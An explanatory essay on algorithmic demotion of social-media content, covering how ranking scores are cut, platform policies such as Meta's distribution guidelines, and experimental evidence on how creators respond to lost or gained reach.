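# Algorithmic demotion and its effect on what people produce

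## What demotion is and how a ranking system carries it out

Algorithmic demotion is the practice of lowering a post, page or account in a platform's rankings instead of deleting it. Anyone with a link can still open the work, but the platform shows it to fewer people. Companies call this downranking or "reduced distribution", while users often call it shadow banning, especially when nobody has told them about it. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, found that Facebook mentioned the technique in passing perhaps from 2015 and certainly from 2017. YouTube announced a similar policy in January 2019, and by 2022 Instagram, Twitter, TikTok, LinkedIn, Tumblr and Reddit all had some version of it.

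A producer is anyone whose work a platform ranks, such as a teenager posting videos, a newspaper or a politician's page. A producer's reach is the number of times the platform shows that work to other people. Demotion lowers reach almost by definition. Whether it also changes what producers make is a harder question, and the answer depends a good deal on how a post gets onto a screen.

### From millions of posts to one screen

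A viewer who opens a feed will look at perhaps a few dozen items, while the platform may hold millions, so the software first makes a quick pass to gather candidates. YouTube's system picks hundreds of videos, largely because they resemble what the viewer has watched or have been popular lately. The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) combines posts from accounts the viewer follows with posts that a retrieval model finds from other accounts, according to documentation X published with its code in 2026. A search engine similarly gathers pages that match a query.

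A model then estimates how this particular viewer would react to each candidate. X's model works from the viewer's past likes, replies, time spent and profile visits, and also from blocks and mutes, as heise online reported in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* (2026). The system adds the estimates up into one number, the ranking score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. A reply might count for more than a like, and a block can count against the post. The system sorts the candidates by score and fills the places from the top, so the score of the last item to get a place works as a cutoff. No engineer sets this cutoff, because it depends on the other candidates for that viewer at that moment.

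The simplest way to demote a post is to multiply its score by a number below one before the posts are sorted. If the multiplier is one half and the system hides posts that score below 0.05, a post that scored 0.20 drops to 0.10 and appears lower on the screen, while a post that scored 0.08 drops to 0.04 and is hidden. Halving a post's score has the same effect on who sees it as doubling the cutoff for that post alone, so the post loses the viewers for whom it would have scored between 0.05 and 0.10.

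This hurts producers who depend on strangers far more than those with devoted followers. Suppose a post would score 0.20 with 200 devoted followers and 0.08 with 800 strangers. Without demotion, it reaches all 1,000. If demotion halves its scores, it reaches only the 200 followers. Had all 1,000 been devoted followers, the same halving would have moved the post down their screens, but it would still have reached all of them.

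The size of a demotion can vary between posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains in *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) that the reduction depends on, among other things, how often the poster has broken its rules before and how confident its systems are in their prediction. An early demotion also reduces later views, because who sees a post tomorrow depends partly on who saw it today.

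### What a platform can demote

Gillespie's longer essay of the same year, *Do Not Recommend?*, describes three ways to demote an item. A platform can keep the item out of the candidate pool, so that users won't see it however far they scroll. It can admit the item but lower its score. Or it can do either of these only for certain viewers, based on their age, region or stated preferences.

A platform can demote everything a person, page or group posts. Facebook did this for years to those that had repeatedly broken its rules. Meta explained in *Content Posted by Repeat Violators of Our Policies* that after a violation or certain demotions, "we expect them to change their behavior", and that those who did not would face stricter demotion. A platform can also demote a topic. Tumblr used to return nothing for a search on "#porn", even though users could post pornographic images and tag them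 that way, and in 2021 Meta began testing a feed with less political content.

Exclusion from recommendations is a narrower measure. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* (2025) sets out separate standards for material recommended to people who do not already follow its source. If a page falls short of them, Meta does not recommend it to non-followers, but the page keeps its place in its followers' feeds. YouTube's 2019 policy was similar. Subscribers could still get a channel's borderline videos as recommendations, and anyone could still find them by searching.

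Removal, unlike demotion, deletes the item or closes the account or community. A warning label tells viewers something about a post without changing its ranking score, though platforms often use labels and demotion together. In Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, posts that outside fact-checkers rate false get both a label and reduced reach, while posts rated "Missing Context" generally get only the label. Loss of advertising income is also separate from demotion, since a video can earn nothing and still reach many people. Reddit's quarantine combines several of these measures. A quarantined community stays open, but newcomers must click through a warning, it can earn no revenue, and its posts disappear from the front page and from search for everyone who has not subscribed.

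Demotion is hardest to distinguish from an ordinary low rank. A post that scores 0.03 because few people want it misses a 0.05 cutoff, and so does a post that scores 0.06 before the platform halves its score. In both cases, the producer sees that the post got very few views.

### Why platforms say they do it

Facebook first published its Content Distribution Guidelines, the list of what it demotes, in 2021. *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (Stepanov, 2021) gave three reasons for demoting content: people had told the company what they disliked seeing, some content might cause harm whatever its author intended, and the company wanted to give creators an incentive to invest in accurate, high-quality work. Only the last reason is about changing what creators produce, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had already argued for it in a November 2018 note.

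Zuckerberg wrote about borderline content, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules without clearly doing so. Facebook's research, he wrote, suggested that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement will then give such posts extra reach, and producers will learn to go as near the limit as they can. Tightening the rules would not help, because engagement would rise in the same way near the new limit. Zuckerberg called this "a basic incentive problem" and proposed to cut the reach of posts as they approached the limit, so that producers would no longer gain by going there.

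The argument is coherent, but there is little public evidence that engagement rises as content gets closer to breaking a rule. Zuckerberg illustrated this rise with two charts that, as Gillespie notes, look mathematical but are not. Gillespie also doubts the underlying theory that every prohibition creates demand for what it forbids, and points out that it presents Facebook as a bystander to human nature. There is better evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's feed, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected for them. But that result concerns political tweets in general, not whether engagement rises near a rule.

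Platform employees privately gave Gillespie less noble reasons for demotion. Demoting a post draws less political criticism than deleting it, and staff can use it when they think something is bad but struggle to say why. Gillespie adds that the platform can keep earning money from the people who seek the material out.

Meta's list has shrunk a great deal since 2021. According to the change log of Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company dropped the guideline on borderline content in October 2023 and fourteen more in July 2025, among them those on ad farms, sensationalist health posts, unoriginal news articles and repeat violators. Set against Neowin's summary of the 2021 list, *Here is the type of content Facebook demotes on its platform*, this appears to leave four main categories:

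- links with clickbait headlines
- engagement bait, meaning posts that beg for likes or shares
- claims that fact-checkers have rated false, with a separate approach in the United States
- posts that Meta's systems predict will break the rules but that nobody has confirmed as violations

Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* covers the last of these, which ranges from hate speech and graphic violence to scams and terrorism. If a reviewer confirms the violation, Meta removes the post.

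Personalised ranking now makes borderline posts less visible to "those who prefer not to see" them. This serves Zuckerberg's purpose much less well, because it removes the viewers who were least likely to engage and leaves the producer with the audience that rewarded the post.

The published list is also incomplete. Meta had removed three guidelines on unoriginal material from it by July 2025, but in March 2026 the company announced that Facebook was reducing the reach of unoriginal content (ProPakistani, 2026). A guideline's removal is therefore poor evidence that Meta has stopped demoting that kind of content.

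### Lower than what?

It is not obvious what baseline a demotion in a ranking should be measured against. In *An end to shadow banning?*, the legal scholar Leerssen (2023) points out that a post is either online or removed and an account is either active or suspended, but every item in a ranking gets some treatment, and one item's gain is another's loss. There is no neutral order that the posts would have been in if the platform had left them alone. Gillespie similarly argues that individual posts have no "normal" reach, because how far a post travels depends on who saw it early, what it competed with and what was in the news that day.

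Gillespie prefers to call the practice "reduction" and treats it as a form of content moderation alongside removal. "Borderline" suggests that complicated human behaviour lies along a single line with a rule drawn across it. "Shadowbanning", by contrast, is too exact. The term comes from early bulletin boards, where a moderator could make one user's posts invisible to everybody else, so a company can truthfully deny shadowbanning while it quietly lowers scores.

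Leerssen thinks the way the software is built makes the baseline problem manageable. Facebook says its feed gathers an inventory of posts, scores them for relevance, and then runs "integrity processes", which check for things like spam and lower some of the scores. Leerssen proposes counting only this later reduction as demotion. In the notation above, the engagement score is the baseline and the multiplier is the demotion. A company that works this way can always tell whether it has demoted a post, which matters in the European Union because the law there requires platforms to inform the people affected.

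Nobody can tell how much reach a demoted post lost, because nobody observes the reach it would otherwise have had. This problem partly remains for averages. YouTube announced in 2019 that watch time on borderline videos from recommendations outside viewers' subscriptions had fallen by 70% on average in the United States. Outsiders have almost no way to check the figure, since YouTube decides which videos count as borderline.

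Leerssen admits that his solution has drawbacks. Taking engagement as the baseline treats a formula the company wrote as if it were natural. It also gives a company that dislikes disclosure a reason to move its cuts from the last step into the score itself.

### Three hard cases

Facebook once gave the "Angry" reaction more weight than a like, then observed that angry reactions went along with misinformation and low-quality posts, and set the weight to zero. Suppose a post has a 0.04 chance of a like, with weight 1, and a 0.02 chance of an angry reaction, with weight 2. It scores 0.08. With the angry weight at zero, it scores 0.04 and misses the 0.05 cutoff, as if someone had halved its score. By Leerssen's test this is not demotion, because the new weights applied to everyone and singled out no post. That seems right as a definition, since otherwise every adjustment to a feed would demote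 somebody. But a producer whose posts draw angry reactions faces the same loss, and perhaps the same reason to change, so evidence about changed weights is still relevant to how producers respond to demotion.

A post can also lose visibility because its competitors are boosted. If a platform raises the scores of enough rival posts to push the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.10, a post scoring 0.08 disappears although its own score has not changed. It would be odd to say that a platform promoting a handful of items has demoted all the others. But doubling every score except those of one disfavoured group has the same result as halving that group's scores, even if the platform calls it a boost. In 2026, Facebook reported that views of original Reels, its short videos, had roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while it was expanding the distribution of original work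 and restricting copies. The figure alone cannot show how much of the increase came from either measure, or from producers making more original videos.

Deezer, a French music streaming service, is a clearer example of demotion. It detects tracks made entirely by AI and keeps them out of its automated recommendations and its editors' playlists. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, puts the number of these tracks at more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. The music stays available, with a label, for those who want it](Deezer), so Deezer is demoting it rather than removing it.

 

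Deezer's exclusion of AI music from its recommendations is a demotion in the strict sense, because the criterion has nothing to do with how listeners react. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human one. Deezer also plans a setting that lets users remove AI music from their own search results. That falls outside the definition because the listener chooses to remove the music, although Deezer decides which tracks the setting covers.

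AI uploads to Deezer rose steadily while the exclusion from recommendations was in force, to nearly 90,000 tracks a day. The policy may still have deterred some people, but the total can't show this, because music generators were spreading at the same time and there is no way to see how many tracks would have been uploaded without the rule. There is reason to expect little deterrence, however, because up to 85% of the streams on fully AI-made tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and someone who fakes streams has little need for recommendations.

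## The steps from lost reach to changed work

Even when producers depend on recommendations, as Deezer's stream fakers do not, a good deal has to go right before demotion changes what they make:

1. The producer values reach.
2. The cut is large enough to matter.
3. The producer notices it.
4. They trace it to the right feature of their work.
5. Changing that feature costs them less than the lost reach.
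6. The change they make is the one the platform wanted.

Zuckerberg's case for demoting borderline content depends on all six steps. If one fails, the producer may keep working as before, or may make a change that doesn't benefit the platform.

### Where the argument can fail

Most people who earn a living through a platform value reach. A hobbyist posting for friends may not, and a publisher with a large mailing list has less to lose than one without. In *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight creators from marginalised groups, most of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. One had worried about her reach when she was more active on Instagram, but stopped caring about it because her effort brought nothing in return. The researchers had looked for people who believed a platform had shadowbanned them, so the study can show that a reaction happens but not how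 common it is.

Whether a cut in reach is large enough to change someone's work depends partly on how often the platform applies it. If a platform halves the reach of offending posts but catches only one in ten, the producer loses 5% of those posts' reach on average, and few people would change their work to avoid that. A producer with mostly devoted followers may lose even less.

A demotion can be hard to notice. Instagram lists posts that it won't recommend, but in a section of the settings called Account Status. Carolina Are (2026), in *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency*, surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing on Instagram, and one objected that having to go and check is not a true notification. Are, who posts pole dancing herself, learned of her own demotion from acquaintances whose posts had stalled. View counts are a poor substitute for a notice. If a producer's videos usually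 get between 200 and 5,000 views, the producer can't tell from one video's count that the platform has halved its reach.

In principle, a producer could adjust without knowing about demotion. Someone who makes more of whatever did well last month will drift away from demoted material, provided the platform demotes it consistently enough for the difference to show over many posts. But they will drift just as readily toward material that the classifier misses.

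Producers who do notice still have to work out what caused the cut. Instagram used to tell Are that a video "may be" in breach of its guidelines on nudity and sexual activity, but its notices now refer only to "our guidelines". Her respondents tried rewriting their profiles and removing links to dance studios. One archived a flagged post and found the next day that Instagram had flagged a different one. Kojah and colleagues heard of creators who stopped posting for a few days or posted selfies to get better treatment from the algorithm. One of them kept using such tactics even though she didn't know whether they worked or were "just superstitious".

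Complying can also make a post worse, since the feature that gets it demoted is often what attracted people to it. One creator in the study by Kojah and colleagues toned down whatever she thought was causing the demotion and got fewer likes as a result. Another wore leggings to satisfy TikTok and found that they got in the way of her dancing. Sometimes the feature is the work itself. When Are asked an adviser at Meta about her status, the adviser suggested that she stop posting pole dancing altogether.

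Finally, a producer can respond to the right signal and still not do what the platform hoped. In 2012 Instagram hid from its search results a set of tags that communities promoting eating disorders used to find one another. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports, from a study of 2.5 million posts, that people largely stopped using the hidden tags and switched to near-identical spellings, about 40 for each original. Posts with the new tags drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments. The hiding may not have caused all of that increase, because the people who learned the new spellings were probably the most committed members. Counting only the original tags would have made the policy look successful.

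### What a demoted producer can do

Complying is only one of the possible responses:

- Comply. One of Are's respondents has stopped making some things she enjoys, to keep her accounts out of trouble.
- Disguise the work. Creators respell words that they think a classifier looks for, or cover bare skin with an emoji.
- Post more. If each post reaches half as many people, twice as many posts will restore the total.
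- Move elsewhere. One creator all but abandoned TikTok because her videos kept stopping at about 200 views, although she had more than 10,000 followers.
- Quit. Another of Are's respondents has often thought of deleting Instagram.
- Ignore it. Some of Are's respondents refuse on principle to edit their videos.

Studies of other kinds of negative feedback suggest that people often ignore it or post more. X lets users attach corrective notes to misleading posts, which reduces how widely those posts spread. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts and compared those whose posts received a visible note with those that had similar posts but whose proposed notes never appeared. In the four weeks after a first note, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% (95%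 confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). The number of misleading posts did not change significantly either. The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material posted 10.2% more.

A note is a public rebuke as well as a cut in reach, and the extra posting may be a reaction to the rebuke. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) found that people posted more often after others rated their contributions badly, while people who got no feedback slowed down. Producers whose reach the platform has quietly cut mostly get little response, so they may be more likely to slow down too.

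### When the mix improves though nobody changes

Suppose 100 producers each publish one post a week. Sixty of the posts are honest and reach 1,000 people each, while the other 40 are sensational and reach 1,500 each, so sensational posts get half of all views. The platform then halves the reach of every sensational post and leaves the reach of honest posts unchanged.

| | Sensational share of posts | Sensational share of views |
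|---|---|---|
| Before demotion | 40% | 50% |
| After demotion, nobody reacts | 40% | 33% |
| 20 sensational producers leave | 25% | 20% |
| 20 sensational producers turn honest instead | 20% | 16% |

In the second and third rows, the mix improved because some producers lost part of their audience or left. This is selection, since no producer changed their work. Only the last row contains adaptation, a change in what a given producer makes. The last two rows look much alike, so someone with only the platform's totals could easily mistake one for the other. To tell them apart, a researcher has to follow the same producers before and after the change and keep track of those who leave.

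Viewers may not care whether creators changed their work or left the platform. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that demotion improves incentives, because creators who left may be publishing the same material elsewhere. Selection can also happen among newcomers. When Reddit quarantined The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, fewer newcomers joined, but *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) found little change in how much members posted or how much racist language they used.

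Some cases fall in between, such as a producer who makes the same things but fewer of them. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment that altered people's feeds, found that users shared fewer toxic posts. Most of the fall came from people using the platform less, especially those most inclined to toxic material, and a smaller part came from a change in what they chose to share. The experiment did not demote anyone's work, but a drop in any count of bad posts can likewise come from either cause.

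### Why disguise can beat honesty

The same figures show how demotion can fail with a producer who understands it perfectly and cares only about reach. Suppose the platform detects a sensational post with probability d and halves the reach of those it detects. The expected reach of an openly sensational post is then

1,500 × (1 − d/2)

An honest post reaches 1,000 people, so it outperforms a dishonest one only when d is greater than two thirds. That threshold is high, but a platform with a good classifier might meet it.

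Now suppose the producer can disguise a sensational post, perhaps by implying what the headline used to state. The disguise puts off some readers, so the post reaches 1,300 people instead of 1,500, but the classifier never detects it. The disguised post reaches more people than an openly sensational one once 1,500 × (1 − d/2) falls below 1,300, which happens when d passes about 27%. It also reaches more people than an honest post, which reaches 1,000, whatever the value of d.

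The producer stays openly sensational until the detection rate reaches about 27%, and disguises the sensationalism at any higher rate. Beyond that point, getting better at detecting open sensationalism achieves nothing. The platform's own figures would still look excellent, because the classifier would find almost no sensational posts.

A harsher penalty doesn't help either. If detected posts lost all their reach, the producer would switch to disguise at a detection rate of about 13%. To make honesty the better choice, the platform also has to catch disguised posts, and with the original penalty it would need to catch more than 46% of them. Producers may also stay honest because they find disguise distasteful or laborious. In this example, disguise gets 300 more views than honesty, so a producer who would give up those views to avoid it will be honest. But honest work can be laborious too,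 and careful reporting usually takes longer than writing a suggestive headline.

### When a score can reward real improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when some scoring rule can get people to do the work an evaluator wants. They distinguished genuine improvement from gaming, which raises what the ranker measures without raising the quality it is meant to reflect. Earlier research on strategic behaviour had mostly treated every attempt to raise a score as manipulation.

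In their model, a producer divides a budget of effort B among m actions, putting xⱼ into action j. The platform cannot see the effort. It sees only features such as clicks or ratings, and each feature i depends on effort like this:

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

The nonnegative number αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of effort on action j contributes to feature i. Each function fᵢ always rises, possibly with diminishing returns. The platform can use any monotone rule to turn the features into a score, meaning that higher features never lower the score and there is always some feature whose increase would raise it. The producer chooses the effort that gives the highest score.

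Whether the platform can get a producer to work on action j depends on how cheaply other actions could replace it. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this the substitutability of j:

κⱼ = the smallest possible y₁ + … + yₘ, where every yₖ ≥ 0 and α₁ᵢy₁ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i

κⱼ is the least effort that does at least as much for every feature as one unit of effort on j. It can't exceed 1, because one unit of j itself always qualifies. If κⱼ is less than 1, the producer can swap j for something else, keep every feature at least as high and use the leftover effort to raise the score further, so no monotone rule will induce any effort on j. If κⱼ equals 1, some linear rule, a weighted sum of the features, makes it optimal to spend the whole budget on j. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any monotone rule can induce a given mixture of actions, a linear rule can too. So if no weighted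 sum can induce the desired work, no other monotone rule based on the same features can either.

One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples is a restaurant on a review site that ranks by ratings and number of visits. The restaurant can pay for good reviews, pay people to check in, or improve its food. Suppose a unit of effort on fake reviews raises ratings by 3, a unit on fake visits raises visits by 3, and a unit on better food raises both by 2. They use these numbers for a student who can cheat on a test, copy homework or study. Cheating raises either measure alone faster, but matching one unit of better food takes two thirds of a unit of each kind of cheating, or 4/3 in total, so κ for better food is 1. If the measures rise in proportion to effort, any rule that gives each between one third and two thirds of the weight makes better food the best choice. If cheating raised its measure by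 5 instead of 3, matching a unit of better food would take only 0.8 units, and no weights would make better food the best choice.

Suppose the platform measures engagement and how harmless a post looks to its classifier. If a unit of effort on honest work raises each measure by 2 and a unit on disguised sensationalism raises each by 3, κ for honest work is two thirds, and the platform cannot make honest work score better by changing the weights. It needs another measure that honest work raises and disguise does not, perhaps what viewers think of the post a week later. If honest work raises that by 2 as well, and all three measures rise in proportion to effort, giving the new measure at least a third of the weight makes honest work score at least as well as disguise per unit of effort. Producers may then find a way to fake the new measure.

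The theorem covers a single producer, or many identical ones, who know the rule and respond to it perfectly, and it leaves out competition between producers for the same places. It also assumes that the platform knows how each action affects each feature. This is a demanding assumption, though *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) cites a large field experiment in Kenya that measured how hard it was for people to manipulate a decision rule. The paper also cites work in which the standard models of strategic behaviour did not reproduce the shifts seen in practice.

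*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models agents who may not fully know the rule or how their actions affect the features, much like the pole dancers guessing at Instagram's guidelines. The agents either pass or fail a classifier, and they put in enough effort to be reasonably likely to pass. Many demotions work in a similar way, and a producer who only has to pass gains nothing from the classifier by improving further.

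## How much producers respond to exposure

The producer in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model cares only about the score. People who post online also do it out of habit, for fun or to talk to friends. Several platforms have run large experiments on how much reach matters to them, but almost all of these gave producers extra reach, so they don't directly measure how producers respond to losing it through demotion.

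### Randomising viewers or randomising producers

Platforms usually test a feed change by showing the new version to some randomly chosen viewers and the old version to the rest. This viewer-side design works well for studying viewers but poorly for studying producers, because nearly every producer has viewers in both groups.

In a December 2022 experiment, a large Asian short-video platform removed half of the videos by small creators, those with fewer than 1,000 followers, from the pool of candidates for 4.5 million viewers. Hu, Huang and Zhang report in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* that these viewers watched 0.33% longer than 9.1 million others. The platform has more than 300 million daily users, so each small creator lost less than 1% of the possible audience. All small creators lost about the same amount, so if they had begun to post less, there would have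 been no unaffected small creators to compare them with.

An author-side experiment randomises producers instead. The platform changes the scores of some producers' posts for every viewer, leaves other producers' scores unchanged, and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in output can be attributed to the change in scores.

This design is harder to run because each viewer has only one feed. The platform therefore has to merge posts ranked under the new rule with posts ranked under the old one, as *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) explains. Every post that moves up pushes others down, including some from the control group. Platforms can limit this effect by changing the scores of only a small share of producers.

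Researchers can also randomise clusters of connected users. The trial in *Feedback Shaping* (2021) did this for a feed that gave weight to encouraging creators, and 5.26% more creators stayed active. A more elaborate version added a further 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. Clusters overlap when people follow many accounts, and *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) notes that these experiments get worse at detecting effects as the network gets denser.

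Changing what people see can also change what they post. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, toxic sharing fell 20% after users saw 27% fewer toxic posts, though their own reach didn't change. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* that a video platform stopped recommending a small set of very popular creators to a tenth of its users for eight days in January 2021. Those users watched 1.34% less than a control group and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their own videos became no more popular, so they weren't responding to a bigger audience.

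Zeng and colleagues think a feed full of stars makes the competition look hopeless, and that users post more when the people they see are closer to their own level. Users may also have uploaded more partly because they were spending less time watching. Under either explanation, demoting a few famous sensationalists might lead ordinary users to post more even before they gained any views. A study of how producers respond to their own reach has to exclude this effect, and only the author-side design does.

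### The Twitter experiment

The largest published author-side experiment took place on Twitter in September 2021. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses data on 4.9 million users. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of all tweets from a third of these users by 16. Most tweets have very low scores, so a boosted tweet might rise from 300th place in someone's feed to 100th. Users didn't know which group they were in, and Twitter did not yet display view counts, so they could notice only extra likes, replies and retweets.

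In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent about six minutes (1%) more on Twitter than the control group, which averaged 589 minutes. They also posted 0.66 (1.7%) more tweets than the control group's average of 38.26, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 3%.

It would be easy to conclude that people barely care about reach. But the boost did not give most people much to respond to:

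| Engagements received during the boost | Control group | Boosted group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 269 | 724 |
| Median | 8 | 8 |
| 75th percentile | 40 | 46 |

The boost nearly tripled mean engagement, but the median boosted user got about as many likes and replies as the median user in the control group. Almost all the extra engagement went to a small minority. Many boosted tweets were probably still too far down the feed for anyone to see. The 1% is therefore an average over a few people who received a lot of extra attention and many who received almost none.

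Mummalaneni and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of each additional engagement. The simplest method, dividing the extra time by the extra engagements, gives 0.013 minutes, or less than a second, per extra engagement. The same calculation for posting gives one extra tweet for nearly 700 extra engagements. But this method gives the most weight to users whose engagement rose most, and someone who has just received thousands of likes may hardly notice one more.

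With their preferred method, which lets the effect vary with a user's characteristics, they estimate that each engagement adds about 8.4 seconds on average, ten times as much, and that every 24 engagements lead to one extra tweet. Among the 1% of users with the largest estimated effects, one more engagement added 2.36 minutes on average, against 0.12 minutes for everyone else. These users tended to have older accounts and more followers but to visit Twitter on fewer days, so they seem more like lapsed enthusiasts than professionals.

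The figures for individual users are predictions from a statistical model, and because those predictions are noisy, the top 1% will look more exceptional than it is. The model predicts that an extra like would lead more than a quarter of users to spend less time on Twitter, which is probably noise as well. Boosted users may also have gained followers, which could distort the estimates. Mummalaneni and colleagues found no evidence of this distortion but could not rule it out.

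### Boosting everyone boosts no one

Mummalaneni and colleagues explain that their 1% result is not a forecast of what a general boost would do, because if Twitter had multiplied everybody's scores by 16, every feed would have kept the same order and nobody would have gained any reach. The boosted users made up only 0.8% of Twitter's active users, so they competed almost entirely with people who had no boost. Their advantage would have been smaller if a larger share of users had been boosted.

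The same is true of demotion. Suppose a platform fills a 10-post feed from 40 candidates, which score 0.40, 0.39 and so on down to 0.01. A post that scores 0.35 ranks sixth. If the platform halves that post's score alone, it falls to 0.175 and drops out of the feed. Now suppose the platform considers three quarters of the candidates objectionable and halves all of their scores, sparing only those at 0.37, 0.33, 0.29 and every fourth post below that. The 0.35 post still falls to 0.175, but it takes the tenth and last place because most of the other posts have fallen too.

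Demotion has the least effect where the objectionable material is most common. If nearly everything that matches a search is clickbait, halving the score of all clickbait barely changes the results. A fixed minimum score would make a difference, because the platform would leave places empty instead of filling them with the highest-scoring clickbait.

Reach is also close to zero-sum, because viewers have limited time and the views that one producer loses mostly go to others. The producers who gain views may then post more. Conversely, Mummalaneni and colleagues raise the concern that boosting some producers might lead those who lose reach to post less. A platform that demotes clickbait would welcome extra posts from other producers, because they would improve the mix of content further. But the fall in demoted producers' output would then overstate the fall in the platform's total output.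 An experiment with a large treated group would also exaggerate the effect of demotion, because its control group would gain reach at the same time.

### How large the response is

Two other author-side experiments also found small average responses. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. Those producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group, and posted 0.19% more.

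In March 2022, the platform that Hu and colleagues studied also ran an experiment on creators. For two weeks it gave about 480,000 small creators a higher weight in its rankings, and they received 266% more exposure than the control group. They made 5.87% more videos and uploaded on 2.89% more days. They also commented more on their own videos, and their follower counts grew far faster.

| Experiment | Extra attention, on average | Extra output |
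|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Lada and colleagues) | 26% more likes | 0.19% more posts |
| Twitter (Mummalaneni and colleagues) | 170% more engagements | 1.7% more tweets |
| Short-video platform (Hu and colleagues) | 266% more exposure | 5.87% more videos |

Dividing one column by the other shows that each extra 1% of attention increased output by between 0.007% and 0.022%. The three measures of attention differ, so the comparison is rough, but all three responses appear small. The short-video platform also shares revenue with its creators, which may be why its figure is the highest.

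Here too, producers vary a lot around the average. Facebook's analysts found that audience size and general activity were among the best predictors of how much a producer would respond. When they split producers by the strongest predictor, one group posted 1.5% more (plus or minus 1.1) and the other 0.11% more (plus or minus 0.17). Facebook then built the prediction into its feed to direct more attention to producers who were likely to post more in response.

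*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) reports much larger effects among people who have had a post do well. The Reddit data cover about two billion posts from 2005 to 2022, and a post counts as viral if it reached the 80th percentile for upvotes, the site's version of likes. Producers who went viral made 183% more posts a day over the next month than similar producers who did not. On TikTok, the figure was 190% in a sample of nine thousand producers.

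These numbers are a hundred times those from Twitter partly because everybody in Srinivasan's comparison actually got a burst of attention and could see which post had earned it. Another reason may be that virality isn't random. Srinivasan shows that the two groups had been posting at similar rates beforehand. The jump in posting was also sudden and then faded, which doesn't fit a producer who is steadily getting better, but would fit somebody who briefly had good material. A person whose house has just flooded may write one post that takes off and several more because there is more to tell, and would have written the later ones even if the first had drawn little attention.

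Srinivasan also ran a randomised experiment in which a thousand automated Reddit accounts left AI-written comments on people's posts. Three comments led to 15% more posts over the following week. Six comments had no effect on average, partly because other users were more likely to downvote them or accuse the accounts of being bots. People posted more when the comments were well received and less when they were badly received. That comparison is weaker evidence, since Srinivasan randomised the number of comments but not how they were received.

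Both parts of the study suggest that the first bit of attention matters most. On Reddit, the first 20 upvotes raised posting substantially, and the next 200 added little by comparison. A small change in reach may therefore have the largest effect on producers who get no response.

### More work, or different work

All these figures are counts of posts, but Zuckerberg's case for demotion depends on producers changing the kind of thing they make. The boosts could not test this directly because they applied to everything a producer posted, which gave producers a reason to make more videos but no particular reason to make different ones. Hu and colleagues did find that the extra videos were no worse in quality.

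Studies of awards and recognition come closer, because awards single out particular posts, but their results conflict. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite one study in which Reddit users who received an award went on to make posts similar to the one that won, and another, on an image-sharing platform, that found the opposite. An award may lead some people to repeat a success and make others feel free to try something new.

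The best evidence on subject matter comes from news organisations. In *Metrics in action*, Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023) used software to sort 2.23 million Facebook posts into 1,005 topics. The posts were published from 2015 to 2019 by 29 news outlets popular with Americans, including the BBC and the Guardian. They tested whether an outlet posted more about a topic the day after its posts on that topic drew unusually high engagement, controlling for how much the outlet, and all the outlets together, had already been covering it.

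Outlets responded to engagement, but only slightly. When engagement with a topic doubled, the topic's share of an outlet's posts rose by 0.02 standard deviations the next day, and the effect was no longer significant after the fourth day. Breitbart, the most responsive outlet, raised its coverage by 0.07 standard deviations. Conservative outlets responded more than liberal ones, though a handful of conservative outlets account for most of the difference. Outlets responded no more strongly to engagement with entertainment or partisan politics than with other subjects, contrary to the common fear that likes turn newsrooms toward gossip and outrage.

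By the same estimate, a demotion that halved engagement on a topic would lower the topic's coverage by 0.02 standard deviations the next day. Mukerjee and colleagues' model also implies that about two thirds of any change in coverage carries over from one day to the next, so a permanent cut might eventually lower coverage by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still small. These figures assume that losing engagement has an equal and opposite effect to gaining it, because the model uses the logarithm of engagement and so treats a halving as the reverse of a doubling.

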